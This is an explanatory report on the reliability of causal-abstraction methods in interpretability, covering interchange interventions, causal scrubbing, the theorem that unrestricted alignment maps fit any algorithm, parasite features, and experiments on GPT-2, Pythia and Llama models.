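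A low score may also result from a failed search. With 16 neurons in the layer, DAS reached 1.00 for both equalities together but at most 0.90 for the first equality alone. If both runs used the same network, the subspace that held the first equality in the successful run should have done almost as well by itself, so the search for the first equality alone probably missed it.

### When a perfect score hides the ingredients

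A subspace that appears to represent a step may also contain other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore looked for smaller parts inside the subspaces they had found. For hierarchical equality, they looked for the identity of the first object within the "first pair matches" subspace, and the IIA was only about 0.5. This suggests that the network had stored the relation itself.

The result was different for BERT, an early language model, which the researchers trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS found a subspace with a perfect IIA for the step "the first word implies the second". But this subspace contained another with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98 for the identity of a single word. The model seemed to store the two words side by side and compute their relation in later layers. The swaps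 still succeeded because copying both words from the source also copies the relation between them.

### Swaps that should change nothing

An interchange intervention usually replaces a step's value with a different one and checks whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is correct. *Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead replaces activations with others that should be equivalent under the explanation, and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

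As *Causal Abstraction* describes it, the method starts with a hypothesis that assigns parts of the network to steps and specifies which parts depend on which. It then works backwards from the output. If a connection doesn't matter under the hypothesis, the method replaces the connection's value with its value on a random input. If the connection does matter, the
replacement comes from a random input on which the receiving part's step has the same value as before. The method repeats this for the parts further back until it has replaced the value of every connection in the network. The score is the share of the original performance that remains.

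In the hand-built network, the input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (u₁, u₂) = (1, 0), and (0, 1, 0, 0) gives (0, 1). If these neurons hold only whether the first pair matches, swapping one value of (u₁, u₂) for the other should not change the output, and the output is indeed False with either. The false hypothesis that they hold whether x₁ = x₃ fails this test. Because x₁ = x₃ is True for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), scrubbing may replace u₁ and u₂ on the first input with their values from the second, which changes the output from True to False.

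However, a false hypothesis can pass scrubbing if it makes finer distinctions than the network does. Suppose someone claims that u₁ and u₂ record the exact values of x₁ and x₂. This is false, because u₁ and u₂ are both 0 whether the input is (0, 0) or (1, 1). Scrubbing does not detect the error, because it only takes replacements from inputs with the same x₁ and x₂, which leave u₁ and u₂ unchanged. In the extreme case, every step is a copy of the whole input and the hypothesis keeps every connection. The only permitted replacement is then the original input, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes for every network. This hypothesis is empty in the same way as the list of steps that gave each XOR input its own string.

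Scrubbing also fails to detect a hypothesis that wrongly gives idle parts a role, as long as the hypothesis keeps the working ones. In the difference network discussed earlier, two extra neurons hold a OR b and a AND b but connect to nothing. If a hypothesis gives these neurons a role in the answer, scrubbing can replace their values without any loss of performance. An interchange intervention would reveal the error, because it would change the algorithm's output but not the network's. Scrubbing misses it because it uses the algorithm only to choose the replacement inputs and never changes a step in it.

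IIA does not always rule out the finer hypothesis. If the step is "the exact values of x₁ and x₂", the hand-built network agrees with the algorithm on every swap, because both outputs depend only on whether x₁ and x₂ match. The full definition of causal abstraction does rule this step out, since τ would have to assign (0, 0) two different values. Researchers who report only an IIA based on outputs have not checked this part of the definition.

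### What a pass depends on

If an algorithm passes, then for the inputs and swaps tested, changing the network's internal states in the places that τ identifies affects the output as the algorithm predicts. This gives an experimenter control over the network, which is much more than agreement on outputs. Each swapped value occurs on some input, but a swap may combine values that never occur together. The experimenter then takes the network's response to such a combination as evidence about how it normally works.

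A high average can also hide a consistent failure. If a network treats one pair of different objects as a match, the IIA might still be 0.99. That may be good enough for some purposes, but *Causal Abstraction* notes that safety may require a perfectly faithful account for certain inputs. Other researchers have proposed scoring an algorithm by its worst disagreement instead of its average.

We could remove the failure by changing the step to "the first pair matches, or it is that particular pair". The algorithm would then agree with the network on every swap, so it would rank higher under the strict definition. But any explanation can be rescued by adding exceptions one at a time, and with this one we could no longer say that the network made a mistake about equality. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation despite its lower score, because it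 is more likely to help with prediction.

The result also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. The same paper describes a circuit with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches but affects nothing, and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. If we treat D₁ as the first equality and swap its value, the output never changes, so the circuit fails the test.

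We can re-describe the circuit by keeping D₁ as the first equality and defining the second equality as "D₁ and D₂ have the same value". This definition is always correct, because the final answer is True exactly when the two equalities agree. The re-description is invertible, and the circuit passes every test under it. Setting the first equality to True, for instance, means setting D₁ to 1 and also replacing the rule for D₂ with one that depends only on x₃ and x₄. Only the second change affects the output, since D₁ is still unused.

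Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that this circuit implements the algorithm, because the re-description gives perfect control over it, but they doubt that saying so explains much. The re-description is not a rotation, because no weighted sum with a cut-off can tell whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. Restricting the map to rotations excludes such tricks, though false steps can still sometimes pass. With no restriction, almost any algorithm that produces the right outputs will pass.

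## With an unrestricted alignment map, every network fits every algorithm

A re-description like the one Geiger, Harding and Icard designed for one small circuit exists for almost any network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove, under a few further assumptions, that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. With the right map, the IIA is 100% across all interchange interventions, including those that swap several steps at once or take a value from a run that already contains a swap.

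### The five assumptions

1. *We can list the possible inputs.* There may be infinitely many, as long as we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. *No layer merges two inputs.* Different inputs always produce different activations, so every layer retains the whole input in some form.
3. *Every output is reachable from every layer.* For each possible answer, some setting of a layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
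4. *The algorithm fits inside the network.* Each step can have its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes the steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. *The network solves the task.*

Under the second assumption, every layer plays the role of the recorder in Chalmers's examples. The sum network, the difference network and the hand-built equality network all violate this assumption. For example, the equality network has identical hidden activations for some inputs that the false step "x₁ = x₃" must distinguish, so that step fails under every alignment map.

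Larger networks rarely merge inputs in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small network trained on hierarchical equality, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models, because the last layer sometimes makes it impossible to output a particular word, but this seems to be rare in practice.

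### A lookup table for four inputs

We can see how the proof works in another small XOR network, which meets all five assumptions:

- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, 2b − a)
- output = 2h₁ + h₂, which counts as 1 if it is above 1.5

On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the activations (h₁, h₂) are (0,0), (0,2), (1,0) and (0,1), which are all different. The outputs are 0, 2, 2 and 1, so the network computes XOR.

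Suppose someone claims that the network computes a AND b as an intermediate step, then answers 1 if a OR b is 1 and the step's result is 0. We can build a map that makes this claim pass.

First, we number the inputs from 1 to 4 and give the activations for input n the new coordinates (n, n). We assign the first coordinate to the step and leave the second spare. Each coordinate is a label for the input, so we can look up a AND b, or any other property of the input, from the first one.

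Next, we deal with the swaps. If we take the step from input j and leave the rest as it was on input i, the new coordinates are (j, i). When i and j differ, no input produces this pair by itself, so we can decide which activations it stands for. The algorithm tells us what the output should be:

| Base | Step from (0,0) | Step from (0,1) | Step from (1,0) | Step from (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
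| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four cells on the diagonal are ordinary runs, which the network already gets right. Of the other twelve, seven should give 1. For each of these, we choose unused activations that make the output 1, such as (3,0), (4,0) and (5,0). For the five that should give 0, we choose activations such as (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.2). There are infinitely many of both kinds, so we can't run out. The network now agrees with the algorithm on all 16 swaps. The full proof does the same in each layer that holds a step, then extends the map to activations that never occur.

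The same construction works for steps other than a AND b. Suppose the claim is instead that the network computes the step a AND NOT b, then answers 1 if either that step or (b AND NOT a) is 1. Replacing the step in the base (0,0) with the one from (1,0) should now give 1 instead of 0, so we assign that pair of coordinates to different activations. We leave the network unchanged and only refill the table, much as Putnam regrouped the states of his rock.

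A rotation has no such freedom. In a layer of two neurons, its only adjustable number is the angle, which determines the results of all twelve swaps together. For the step a AND b, the best angle gives agreement on 12 of the 16 swaps, compared with 11 for a step with no effect on the output.

### Training the map

A map that exists may still be impossible to find. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps on swaps, as in DAS, and measured the IIA on other swaps. They compared three levels of flexibility:

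- An *identity map* leaves the activations as they are, and a search chooses which neurons to assign to each step.
- A *linear map* is the rotation that DAS uses.
- A *RevNet*, or reversible residual network, is a neural network whose input we can always recover exactly from its output. Adding layers or neurons makes it more flexible.

Their first task was hierarchical equality, which they tested on networks with three layers of 16 neurons and more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the IIA for the two equalities fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. This pattern seemed to show where the network keeps the two equalities separate and where it has already combined them. It disappeared with a more flexible map, a ten-layer RevNet, which gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer.

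The most flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing about equality. Guessing would give about 50%. As the networks trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

The algorithm that stores only a copy of the first object was an exception, and its IIA stayed near 50% with all three types of map. To find out why, the researchers trained a RevNet on only 1,000 swaps, and it fitted more than 99% of them. With the usual 1.28 million, it never fitted more than 55%, even of the swaps it was trained on. They conclude that the RevNet was probably too small to represent a map as complicated as the one in the proof.

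The network's activations suggest why the map was so complicated. In the third layer, the closest two inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart. The closest two that disagreed on at least one equality were about 0.015 apart, or 45 times as far. The network had kept the identity of the first object but made the relevant differences so small that they were very hard to use. A larger RevNet might have succeeded, so the failure is weak evidence that unrestricted maps can reject a false algorithm.

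### Language models that cannot do the task

The second task was to name the indirect object, using the algorithm whose single step records whether the giver's name came second in the opening. Sutter and colleagues tested four models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many points in training. The researchers intervened in the middle layer and assigned half of that layer's dimensions to the step.

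Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn the task, but RevNets aligned the algorithm with all four. IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, but lower for the fully trained 31M and 70M models. By this measure, the two small models implemented the algorithm better before training than after it. The researchers suggest that training may have concentrated these models' activations in a few directions, making it harder for a RevNet to extract the relevant information.

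They then followed the 410M model through training. It starts to get the task right around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave almost perfect IIA at every point they tested, including before training began. RevNets with one or two layers became perfect later, while linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The theorem needs this assumption because of the diagonal cells in the lookup table, where the base and the source are the same input. In those cells the swap changes nothing, so undoing the map restores the original activations. If the network gets that input wrong, it will still get it wrong after the swap, whichever map is used.

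But when researchers draw the base and source inputs at random, the two are hardly ever the same. When they differ, the map can send the network to whichever activations produce the right answer. A network that fails on ordinary inputs can therefore have a perfect IIA, because the map has learned the task instead of the network. Researchers can detect these cases by comparing the IIA with the model's ordinary accuracy. Linear maps can have this problem too, as their IIA on Pythia was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

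### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

For networks that do solve their task, a stricter check starts from a network whose algorithm we know. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues use a task with three pairs of objects. Let p, q and r mean that the first, second and third pairs match. The correct answer is (p AND q) OR (q AND r), which always equals q AND (p OR r). The first formula has the steps "p AND q" and "q AND r", and the second has the steps "q" and "p OR r".

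The researchers trained one network to hold the steps of the first formula in particular neurons of its second layer. They did this by including swaps in the training and requiring the network to respond as the formula predicts. They trained another network on the second formula in the same way. Both networks answered more than 99.9% of inputs correctly.

Identity and linear maps identified the right algorithm each time. In the second layer, the formula the network had been trained to use got a perfect IIA, while the other got about 0.75 in the first network and about 0.65 in the second. With RevNets, the difference almost vanished in the first network, and both formulas scored perfectly in the second network. We therefore cannot use a RevNet to determine which algorithm a network uses, even when we know there is a right answer and a simpler map can find it.

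### The non-linear representation dilemma

Using only linear maps might also give the wrong answer, and the same appendix contains a possible example. In networks trained on the three-pair task in the ordinary way, the linear IIA for "p AND q" and "q AND r" in the last two layers rose at first and later fell. The networks may have stopped computing these steps, or, as Sutter and colleagues tentatively suggest, they may have kept computing them but stored them in a form that no rotation can isolate. RevNets gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout, but they would probably have done so whether or not the networks were still computing the steps.

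The *non-linear representation dilemma* is that we may miss steps the network stores non-linearly if we allow only linear maps, but every algorithm passes if we allow all maps. Between these extremes, more complex maps give higher scores, and we have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers never settled a similar dispute about probes, which are small models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations.

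### Whether the network computed the step

Even if a complicated map succeeds, the map may have computed the steps instead of the network. The circuit that Geiger and colleagues call M*, which has the unused variable D₁, is small enough to check which one did. Its output copies D₂, and the map counts the second equality as true if D₁ and D₂ are equal.

Take (0, 0, 0, 1) as the base. Its first pair matches and its second does not, so D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0. For the source, take any input whose first pair differs. The swap then works as follows:

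1. The map reads the first equality as True. Because D₁ and D₂ differ, it reads the second as False.
2. We replace the first equality with its value from the source, False.
3. We convert the two False values back into the circuit's own variables. A False first equality gives D₁ = 0. A False second equality means that D₁ and D₂ differ, so D₂ = 1.
4. The circuit copies D₂ to the output, which is now True, as the algorithm predicts.

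The algorithm's last operation compares the two equalities. Here the map made that comparison in the third step, and the circuit only copied the result. The second equality also comes too late to be a step towards the answer, because the map can compute it only from D₂, which is the answer.

Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for whether M* represents a matching first pair: something in the system must carry the information, the system must use it for the task, and the information must be capable of being wrong. No set of activations in M* meets these conditions, so they consider the operation that sets the first equality to True. If the first pair already matches, this operation leaves the circuit's behaviour unchanged, and in that sense the circuit represents the match.

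This shows what an experimenter could do to the circuit. Someone who explains an answer by intermediate steps also claims that the network computes those quantities on the way to its answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that two models may agree exactly under matching interventions while it remains open where the lower-level model represents each variable. To settle that, we also have to assign each variable its own block of the model.

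### Accepting the theorem

Geiger and colleagues do not try to refute the theorem, and are inclined to say that the network implements the chosen algorithm, as they did for M*. They start from the view that a good causal explanation lets us predict what would happen if things were different and lets us control the system. An unrestricted map does both perfectly for the chosen algorithm, and it lets us change one step while leaving the others alone. They also suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm.

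However, to fill in the recipe's lookup table, we must already know what the algorithm predicts for every swap and which activations produce each output. Anyone who knows this could write the desired activations into the layer directly, without using the algorithm.

As with M*, they doubt that implementing an algorithm is enough for the algorithm to explain much. They find it hard to see what more than implementation we could ask for if we cared only about a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one network at one time. But we usually want to know what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, and many tasks have no exact boundary.

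They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect success when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. This prediction depends on the arrows setting the right internal state. A lookup table built from shapes and faces has no entry for arrows, so it gives us no reason to expect success.

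### Overfitting and new names

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Constructing it requires complete information about the network and the swaps, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

Overfitting cannot explain all of the experiments, though. Reversible networks learned maps for every algorithm tested except the one that copies the first object, and the reported scores come from swaps outside the training data. Geiger and colleagues write that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn the required maps, but this fits only the results for that algorithm.

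In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, even a RevNet could no longer align the algorithm with the randomly initialised 410M model. With the trained model, a RevNet still gave a perfect IIA, and a linear map gave a reasonably high one. The map for the random model had apparently depended on the particular names, as a lookup table would.

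This is the best reply to the theorem so far, but it distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which is easier than distinguishing two algorithms in the same trained network. On the three-pair task, RevNets fitted both formulas on held-out swaps. Those swaps came from the same distribution as the training data, so a harder test on inputs from a different distribution might still have distinguished the formulas.

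### Whether linear encoding justifies a restriction

The other reply is to restrict the maps in advance. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has only 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to store a separate answer for each of 1.28 million swaps. But we need a reason to think that networks store their steps in a form that we can find with a rotation.

One reason is that layers compute weighted sums, so a later layer can easily read a quantity stored along a direction. Linear methods have also worked well on tasks that include arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and games. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. However, the studies they list assumed that a linear method could find any variable that was present, so those studies can show that linear encoding is common but are unlikely to discover exceptions.

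Some smaller networks are exceptions. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so symbols at different positions could share a single line. Other findings are less clear exceptions. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, but the circle lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace that a rotation can isolate.

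The Pythia results also seem to favour linear encoding, since the linear IIA rose as the model got better at the task. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. They recommend linear maps to researchers who already have reason to expect linear encoding. Otherwise, they see no way to avoid some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

Another option is to limit how far a map can stretch the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that cannot increase the distance between two points. Such a map could not enlarge the tiny differences that still distinguished the first objects in the equality network. But the limit would also rule out a step that the network actually stores in small differences, so it too needs evidence about how networks encode information.

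*Parasite Features* argues that researchers should still try more flexible maps when simple ones fail, because the evidence for complex representations is growing, but that they should then check each apparent causal pathway carefully. Even a small amount of extra flexibility can cause trouble. In one of the paper's tests, combining a rotation with a more general linear map made it more likely that the gender of a sentence's subject would appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

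## With linear alignment maps, false steps can still pass

A rotation is too constrained to encode a lookup table, but it can combine two directions that the network never connects. Swapping activations along the combined direction transfers a quantity from one to the other, and the output then changes as if the network had already been using that quantity.

### A direction with two unrelated parts

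Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the network computes:

- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x
- output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies its input to its output through h₃ alone. The neuron h₁ is *disconnected*, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The neuron h₂ is *dormant*, since it could affect the output but is 0 on every input.

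With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and do not differ in h₂, and the swap adds half of this difference, 2, to each of these neurons. The new activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃. The value along this direction varies between inputs only because h₁ does, but changing it affects the output only through h₂. If we instead replace both h₁ and h₂ with their source values, the activations are (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

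Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the position of the repeated name to heads in layers 9 to 11. Layer 8 also has a block of 3,072 neurons, which earlier work had found to contribute little. The block outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation on swaps, to find two directions meant to hold the name's position, one in this block and one in the model's running total after layer 8.

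The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, and how often it changed the answer. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average. The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after removing the part that the relevant later weights map to zero.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
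|---|---|---|
| Direction in the block of neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping one direction in the block removes almost half of the preference, but swapping the whole block, including that direction, slightly strengthens the preference. This is the same pattern as in the small network. The direction in the running total shows no such conflict. Everything the model computes at that position must pass through the running total, so nothing can bypass it. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random ones and still found a direction in its activations, with an even stronger effect.

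### Whether ignored directions are a fault

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". A layer's activations vary with the input along some directions, while the next weights respond to others. Training doesn't force these directions to match, so even a faithful representation will usually have a part that doesn't affect the output of later weights. In their view, a swap that uses this part reveals a fact about the network's geometry.

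They support this by applying the test to h₃, the neuron that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and h₃ is only partly aligned with it. By their calculation, removing the part of h₃ that doesn't affect the output leaves a fifth of its effect, so the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8.

This figure depends on whether we rescale the remaining vector, which is shorter than the original. Wu and colleagues leave it unscaled. If we rescale it to length one, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the new activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the swap loses nothing. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would increase the loss, but this calculation shows otherwise. The rescaled test doesn't catch the suspicious direction either. The output depends on only one direction, so removing the part of any vector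 that doesn't affect the output leaves that direction. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test is a good one.

Makelov and colleagues call the labels in this network artificial, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the faithful and suspicious directions. They argue that GPT-2 is different, because such a rotation would have to mix the block's neurons with the running total that bypasses them.

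The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and report scores of around 85% in their own study of another language model. They point out that a large fall in preference need not change the answer. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference halves but the model still gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues consider it significant that a single component shifts the preference so far, because three such components together would change the answer.

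Wu and colleagues are right that an ignored part doesn't prove a step false. The conflict between the results of swapping the direction and swapping the whole block is better evidence, since a block that held the name's position for later use should have an effect when we swap all of it. But nobody relying on interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) would have accepted this direction at 4.2%, and a false step that passed with a high score would be more worrying.

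### How gender can seem to control a verb

The following example is invented for this report. A layer holds two numbers, (g, n). Here, g is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and n is −1 if the subject is singular and +1 if it is plural. The network writes a plural verb when n is above 0 and a singular verb when n is below 0, and never uses g to choose the verb.

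Consider the alignment map that turns (g, n) into (g, n − 1.5g). It is linear, and we can undo it by adding 1.5g back to the second coordinate. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, a swap of gender works as follows:

1. The base (−1, −1) becomes (−1, 0.5) under the map.
2. We replace the first coordinate with the source's, which gives (1, 0.5).
3. We undo the map. The second number is now 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the state is (1, 2).

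The value of n has gone from −1 to 2, and the network writes a plural verb. In the opposite swap, n goes from −1 to −4 and the verb stays singular. Every swap between the two genders therefore agrees with the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. This happens because the second coordinate mixes number and gender. The swap is meant to change only gender, so it holds that coordinate fixed, which forces number to change.

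A rotation can't do quite as much, because it writes along the same direction it reads from. The best direction here is at 45° between g and n. Swapping along it takes (−1, −1) to (0, 0), so n only reaches the boundary between singular and plural. No rotation can transfer more than half of the difference in g to n, but half may be enough. If g's two values were −3 and +3, the 45° swap would move n from −1 to 2, and the false step would pass under a rotation too.

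### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues turn this construction into a theorem. A *discriminative direction* separates inputs according to some property, as g does for gender. A *steering direction* changes the output in a predictable way when we move along it, as n does for the verb. A *parasite feature* is an apparent intermediate step that an alignment map creates by using the first to push activations along the second, although the network does not connect them. The theorem has three conditions:

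1. *Steerability.* Activations further than δ_steer above zero along the steering direction always give one output, and those further than δ_steer below zero always give the other.
2. *Discrimination.* Inputs with the property lie above δ_disc along the discriminative direction, and inputs without it lie below −δ_disc.
3. *Sufficient separation.* The two directions are not parallel, and gap/spread > (max + δ_steer)/(2δ_disc).

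Here "gap" is the smallest distance between any input's activations and a steering threshold, and "max" is the furthest any input lies from zero along the steering direction. "Spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

The third condition concerns the factor by which the map multiplies a difference in the property when writing it to the steering direction, which is 1.5 in the example. The right-hand side is a factor large enough to move any input across the boundary when the class changes. The left-hand side is the factor at which variation within a class could start to move inputs across the boundary. A suitable factor exists if the left-hand side is larger. If g varied by up to 0.2 among feminine subjects, swapping one for another would shift n by at most 0.3, which is too little to change the verb.

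If the conditions hold, some invertible linear map makes the false algorithm agree with the network on every swap, even if the two directions are perpendicular and concern unrelated properties. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, but the classes must lie further apart, with δ_disc greater than max + δ_steer, because a rotation cannot amplify anything. This is why the 45° swap fails when g is ±1 and succeeds when it is ±3.

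Like the theorem about unrestricted maps, the proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs, which is not among the three conditions. In the example, the network writes a singular verb for "the woman", but the gender rule requires a plural one, so comparing the rule with ordinary behaviour is enough to show that the rule is false. That comparison cannot detect a false step in an algorithm that gets the right answers.

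### Gender and verbs in Pythia-1B

Sutter and colleagues tested the gender rule on Pythia-1B, a language model that handles both gender and number well, using only sentences with singular subjects. They trained two kinds of map on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 others. One was the usual rotation. The other, *rotation+linear*, applies a rotation and then an invertible linear map to only two of the resulting coordinates. They swapped one of those two.

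They measured how much a swap changed the odds of a plural verb against a singular one. In Pythia-1B, rotations had some effect, while rotation+linear had a strong effect across many layers. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, rotations multiplied the odds by about 8 and rotation+linear by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were 13 and 12. Rotations alone can thus produce a sizeable false effect in a real model, although a change in the odds does not always change which verb is more likely.

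A further test used Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta, and sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", each followed by a request for the overall sentiment. The adjectives should decide the answer, but the researchers trained a rotation+linear map to make the topic decide it, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives had not appeared in training, swapping the topic made the intended answer 37 times more probable relative to the other.

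That result matters for the best reply to the theorem about unrestricted maps. The reply was that maps for a random network failed on new names, but a parasite feature carries over to new words just as a genuine step would, because it uses directions that treat "breakfast" and "banquet" alike.

### A carry step in Llama-3.1-8B

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) includes the hypothesis that models use a carry step in addition, which is far more plausible than the idea that gender controls verbs. Under this hypothesis, a model adding 27 and 64 adds the ones digits, detects that their sum exceeds 9, and adds one to the tens. If we replace this "carry" with "no carry" from the run on 18 + 11, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

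Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, so the hypothesis agrees with its ordinary behaviour. Rotations could not isolate a carry step in the model, but rotation+linear maps produced the predicted answers with high accuracy, especially in layer 20. From these scores alone, someone could conclude that the carry step is there and that a rotation is too weak to find it.

Two further experiments count against this. In the first, Sutter and colleagues trained maps that use the same carry information to change the answer by some amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. All of them succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. A carry never changes a sum by 7, so the map must be supplying the connection between the carry and the change of 7. Success with 10 is therefore no evidence that the model supplies the connection between the carry and the change of 10.

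They also removed the two dimensions that the map had found and let the model do its sums without them:

| Condition | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Model untouched | 99.1% |
| Found subspace removed | 98.8% |
| Random two-dimensional subspaces removed | 99.12% (± 0.13) |

The drop of 0.3 points is slightly larger than expected from the random subspaces, but tiny for a step that addition supposedly needs. With random ones digits, 45 of the 100 possible pairs produce a carry, so a model that ignored carries would get almost half of the sums wrong. The small drop is strong evidence that the model does not use this subspace, but not proof, because networks can compensate for ablated parts. The model could also have a carry step elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

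### Mapping what each position does

The ablation can't be repeated for the gender rule, because the model never follows that rule and so has no accuracy to lose. Sutter and colleagues therefore also used an *intervention landscape*. They moved a randomly chosen test prompt to different points in the plane formed by the map's two coordinates and recorded how the output changed at each point. They then marked where the prompts lie without intervention.

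In the made-up example, "the man" and "the woman" lie at (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Both are in the region where the network writes singular verbs, far from the line n = 0, beyond which it writes plural ones. The landscapes for gender in Pythia-1B and the carry in Llama-3.1-8B looked much the same. The two classes of prompt differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other, and all the prompts lay in a region where the output did not change.

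For comparison, the researchers trained a rotation+linear map on true number agreement, where the subject's number determines the verb. Singular and plural subjects lay in their own output regions, so moving along the direction that separated the prompts also changed the verb. The same flexible map can produce either picture, which suggests that the parasitic pattern is not just a result of how the researchers drew the plot.

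The landscape still needs interpretation. Sutter and colleagues define parasite features as linking "causally independent" directions, but they say that independence is hard to define inside a network and offer only sufficient signs of it, such as the directions being perpendicular or concerning properties that a competent speaker knows to be unrelated. We know from grammar that gender and verb number are unrelated. For a task that nobody understands in advance, such knowledge may be what the explanation was supposed to provide.

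### States that the network never reaches

Part of the problem is that a swap can put a network into a state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. The paper also measures how far activations depart from natural ones under several common methods, including a version of DAS.

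A departure is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. It is *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU units whose values add up to a score, where anything above zero means class A. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, they add the average difference between the classes to each B state:

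| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both changed states count as A, so the intervention seems to succeed. But the first counts as A only because of the third unit, which is never active on a natural input. When the researchers moved that state back to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the third unit became inactive and the score returned to zero.

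They propose a penalty for swapped activations that lie far from natural ones with the same step values. When they added a small amount of this penalty to a version of DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, the departure from natural activations shrank and the IIA did not fall. In a synthetic task, they trained the map on a modified penalty alone, without the usual DAS objective. The departure was 0.007 on their measure, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and the IIA was just as high. They warn that a smaller departure reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it. They also have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

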